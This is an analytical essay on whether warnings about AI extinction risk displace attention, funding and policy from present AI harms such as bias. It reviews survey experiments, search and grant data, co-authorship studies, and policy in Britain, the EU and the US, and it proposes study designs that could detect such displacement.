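The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it mixed likelihood with impact, so they measured the two separately in the second experiment and used all three scales in the third. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

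| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
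| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the adjusted p-values correct for the number of tests.

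The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result that supports the distraction argument is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate risks, which just misses the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. The average of the two estimates is −0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, judging by the unadjusted p-values. A large effect on this measure is therefore unlikely, but the experiments don't rule out a fall of a little over a third of a point out of ten.

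### What five headlines cannot settle

People who read five headlines once get much less exposure than a minister who hears about extinction at every meeting for a year. Short texts often change little, whatever their subject. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that AI able to threaten jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The researchers concluded that beliefs about automation are stubborn. However, the Zurich headlines did change beliefs about catastrophe, so they were strong enough to have some effect.

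Rating scales also don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose which to address. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings of the risks and measured support for AI policies, which come closer to such a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the three ratings.

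In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title. She says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

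Longer exposure is harder to study. In March 2026, people at Harvard University attended a talk, a debate and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 of them gave a median estimate of existential risk of 70 per cent afterwards. The survey covered the probability of catastrophe, the priority it deserved and people's confidence in their estimates, so it could not show whether anyone had become less worried about bias. The attendees were also an unusual group, because they had chosen to come to an event about extinction.

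*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent of them, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. These were the three most common choices, and an even spread would have given every risk 12.5 per cent. The experts' concerns covered both kinds of danger, but a single survey cannot show whether more of them would have chosen disinformation if nobody had talked about extinction.

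Campaigners who want to prevent a catastrophe may also have a reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to a message that covered jobs, privacy and harm to children first, then the attack on Hugging Face, and finally the risk of catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and what people say about a message is weak evidence of what they will do. But if campaigners follow this advice, their campaigns against extinction will also publicise present harms.

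### Worry and attention

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in climate change for much longer. Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat grows, they worry less about others. Some studies found that concern about the climate fell during the 2008 recession, and the Covid-19 pandemic later provided a much bigger test of the hypothesis.

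Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, three of which did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose Covid.

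People tweeted about climate change much less, though. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million British tweets that recorded a location. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of those from the year before the pandemic and 0.064 per cent of those from March to August 2020, a fall of more than half.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to Covid rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that people have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

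Not every study has found the same result. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid surged. This association was strongest in 2020 and then weakened. Tweets are an imperfect measure of their writers' worry, but *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, also calls the evidence mixed and cites work showing that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts.

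If Sisco and colleagues are right, Hoes and Gilardi may have measured the wrong thing, because people could stay as worried about biased software as before while newspapers and politicians spent much less time on it. The critics of 2023 complained mostly about that loss of attention. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, wrote about money and the attention of lawmakers.

The comparison with Covid is imperfect because a pandemic and the climate are separate subjects, while extinction and bias are both stories about AI. A newspaper that appoints an AI reporter because of a warning about extinction can also have that reporter cover hiring software. This spillover could offset the competition for space, and only data about AI can show whether it does.

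### Five kinds of record from 2023

Erich Grunewald tried to assemble data on whether attention to distant risks displaces attention to present harms at the end of 2023, after the open letters of that spring. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

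On policy, he cited President Biden's executive order, which Buolamwini herself called "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and few bills become law.

His search data came from Google and began in January 2022. He assumed that interest in AI generally affects both interest in existential risk and interest in present harms, and tried to separate the two effects. In its simplest form, such a model is

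$$y_t = \beta x_t + \gamma g_t + u_t$$

where $y_t$ is search interest in a topic such as copyright at time $t$, $x_t$ is interest in existential risk from AI, $g_t$ is interest in AI generally, and $u_t$ is everything else. $\beta$ is the effect he wanted to know. These are some of his estimates, in standard deviations:

| Topic | Effect of interest in existential risk | 95% range | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
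| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

A change of 0.3 standard deviations would move a typical day up to about the 62nd percentile or down to about the 38th. The range excluded zero for only four of the 14 topics Grunewald tested, and two of those went up while two went down. He mentioned copyright as a possible exception to his finding of no distraction, but the estimate for "AI ethics" is also below zero. Copyright is a poor measure because most people who search for it are not thinking about AI.

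These estimates show cause and effect only if nothing in $u_t$ also affects $x_t$, which is hard to believe. Anyone following Bender's dispute with the Future of Life Institute over its letter might have searched for both her and extinction, which would produce a positive $\beta$ even if interest in one did not increase interest in the other. The model also implies that interest in existential risk raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, the group Buolamwini founded, by three times as much as searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of extinction, so the estimates probably reflect something other than the effect of that interest. Grunewald acknowledged that his assumptions were not accurate and called this part of the evidence weak.

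On Twitter, well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. This shows that the quarrel made some critics more prominent, but not whether anyone gave more attention to the people harmed.

Grunewald's last comparison, with environmentalism, gave some support to both sides. Defenders of AI safety sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald thought that a few conservationists do make this complaint, and that it might be justified, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

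### Where the money went

Grants are better evidence about resources than searches are. Grunewald listed what the Ford and MacArthur foundations had given to three organisations that work on present harms. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers makes them easier to compare:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
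| Ford to DAIR | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

All three went up. MacArthur also gave DAIR $1 million in 2021, and Grunewald lists no later grant to replace it. Foundations take months to decide, so they may have planned some of the 2023 grants before extinction risk was in the news. The list is also too short to show what smaller groups received.

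Larger pledges followed in November 2023, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms and AI in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme covering work, education, culture and democracy. These pledges seem inconsistent with the claim that talk of extinction had left little money for present harms, though the foundations might have given more without such talk.

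Whether funding for existential risk displaces work on present harms depends largely on where the money comes from. Some of the largest donors to AI safety research had previously supported work on pandemics, farm animals or malaria. If the donors cut funding for those causes to pay for AI safety, they drew money away from those causes rather than from work on biased software. A university department that replaces a lecturer in AI ethics with one in AI safety is a much clearer case of displacement, but nobody seems to have counted such decisions.

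### The scare of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic produced a much more sudden burst of interest than anything in 2023. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 per cent in September compared with August. A rise that large usually means that very few people had searched for the phrase before. A 5,000 per cent rise from 200 searches, for example, would give 10,200, which is still a tiny number for Google. The figure also comes from a report by the maker of a learning app, and does not cover searches about bias or jobs.

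Interviews give some idea of where the new attention went. In Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a congressman who had already introduced bills to increase oversight of AI describes parents approaching him at a school hockey match to ask what was going on. The chief executive of a company that sells compliance software to medical device makers said that about half his customers had raised worries about AI that week, and his own staff decided to review all their systems for managing risk. Errors in this field could give a patient the wrong drug, which is a present harm. These anecdotes cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that a warning about extinction can make people check ordinary software more carefully.

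No published count yet seems to compare news coverage, grants or legislation on both kinds of risk before and after that month.

### Two communities that rarely work together

A study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, often comes up in this argument. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics, and looked at who had written papers together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community.

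If collaborators had paired up at random, the figure would not have been zero. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 used only the safety keywords and 1,003 only the ethics keywords. Random pairing among these people would put about

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 \approx 51\%$$

of collaborations within one community. The division is therefore real, but 83 per cent is less extreme than it sounds. A further 2,328 authors, slightly more than half, had used keywords from both lists.

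Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of this concentration arises because a few scientists have a great many co-authors, as in most fields.

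The second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, covers 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. It places 95.4 per cent of them in a category called "disengagement", which includes papers that mention the other field in passing. By a stricter measure, 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and 59 tried seriously to connect the two.

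A language model assigned these categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not fully independent. This problem probably does not affect the very high figure for disengagement, because most papers in any technical field discuss only their own subject.

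Neither study measures displacement. Two fields can both grow even if their researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller's data include almost as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959), though ethics might have grown larger without competition from safety.

Displacement could even make the fields look better connected. If a researcher who has studied bias for years switches to deceptive AI because that is where the grants are, ethics loses a researcher, but she appears as a link between the communities in a study of co-authors. Some of the 2,328 authors with keywords from both lists may have made this move. The dates of their papers would show how many switched, and in which direction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding and lobbying out of their study, though they think these may be the main cause of the hostility between the fields.

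### Britain's summit and its institute

Government decisions are closer to what the critics had in mind. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the autumn of 2023. Britain then held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of the four discussions of risk there dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions, had complained beforehand that the summit left out the people AI affects most.

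The summit is the best example from 2023 for the distraction argument, since a two-day meeting has a fixed number of sessions. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation, which is a convenient explanation but could be true. The summit also drew attention to what it left out. On the first day Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in a London speech whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The $200 million pledge from American foundations was part of the same announcement. A few months later, a House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

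Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute and promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the critics' main concerns. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it kept its research on loss of control.

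But party politics explains the institute's shift from bias to security at least as well as fear of superintelligence does. The change came days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. Work on bias had become politically awkward in Washington, and the British government wanted American investment. The new name also dropped "safety", the word that people worried about extinction use for their own field. Fraud and child abuse are present harms too, and the institute has since helped to run the experiments on AI persuasion.

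### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the two kinds of risk. One set covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, a new law postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Another set covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, including checks for loss of control. The European Commission's power to enforce this set began in August 2026 as planned.

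This appears to fit the distraction argument, but the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were more than a year late, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models had been ready since July 2025. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked the EU for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. Industry therefore did not single out the rules on discrimination, and it got a delay only for the rules whose standards were missing. The new law also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and the rules for general-purpose models include duties on copyright.

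A critic could still argue that the standards were late because officials and experts spent their time on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. This is plausible, and researchers could check it against staff records.

### American states and Washington

American state legislatures can deal with distant risks and present harms at the same time. Several state laws on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. California now requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, and requires companies that offer chatbot companions to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

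California also provides a case for the view that distant risks displace present harms. In autumn 2025, Gavin Newsom signed the law on catastrophes, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But he signed the law on chatbot companions the same day as the veto. Business groups had lobbied hard against the vetoed bill because it would have affected almost every large employer, while the law on catastrophes applies to a handful of companies. Cost to business seems to explain his choices better than the distance of the risk does.

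A count of laws can also overstate their effect. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, finds that the reports discuss algorithmic bias but mostly reduce it to a requirement for companies to assess their models' risks. The study argues that this treats harms as individual and ignores wider causes. If this approach came from AI safety, it would be a subtle form of displacement, because policymakers would still be discussing bias but proposing a different remedy. However, risk assessment is a standard tool in environmental and financial regulation, so lawmakers did not need AI safety researchers to suggest it.

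In Washington, both kinds of risk became lower priorities at the same time. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order, which covered both bias and dangerous models. Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii* describes American policy under Trump as aiming for as few regulatory obstacles as possible, despite repeated warnings of extinction. Both causes seem to depend heavily on whether the government wants to regulate AI at all. If they mainly competed, one should have gained when the other lost.

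People worried about distant risks and people worried about present harms have sometimes been allies. In 2025, a bill in the US Congress included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Groups concerned with children, civil rights and catastrophic risk all opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of predictions about superintelligence, said that year that he had been wrong to argue that attention to distant risks distracts from present harms. He thought neither public opinion nor policy had borne this out, and that the two camps had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

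### A study that could detect displacement

All these cases lack a comparison with a similar place where nobody talked about extinction. Economists have found ways round this problem in other fields. In 2007, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed that the American government was less likely to send relief to a foreign disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how much help victims need, so competition for news coverage probably caused the difference.

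Something similar might work for September 2026. Coxon's warning was major news in many places, but a local election or a flood must have kept it off the front page in others. A researcher could count stories about biased or harmful AI in both sets of newspapers over the following months, after the election or flood had passed. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, offers a scheme for sorting documents by whether they address short-term problems, long-term problems or both, and the last category would keep stories about rogue agents from counting for only one side. The estimated effect is

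$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the average number of stories a month in newspapers that gave the warning prominence and $B$ the average in the others. If $A$ rose from 40 to 44 and $B$ from 40 to 50, the warning would have cost present harms about six stories a month, even though coverage increased everywhere. If the figures were the other way round, it would have added six.

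An experiment on officials would reveal more about policy than another survey of the public. Several hundred legislative staff could receive regular briefings for six months, with a randomly chosen half also briefed on extinction. They would then divide a fixed budget among AI problems, such as hiring software, fraud and loss of control, and problems unrelated to AI. The unrelated problems should be included because extra money for preventing extinction might come from roads or defence.

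Research funding is the hardest area to study from outside, because foundations publish the grants they award but not the proposals they reject. Displacement would show up among the good proposals on bias or working conditions that were turned down. To look for it, researchers would need foundations to share those proposals and the reviewers' scores from before and after existential risk became a priority.
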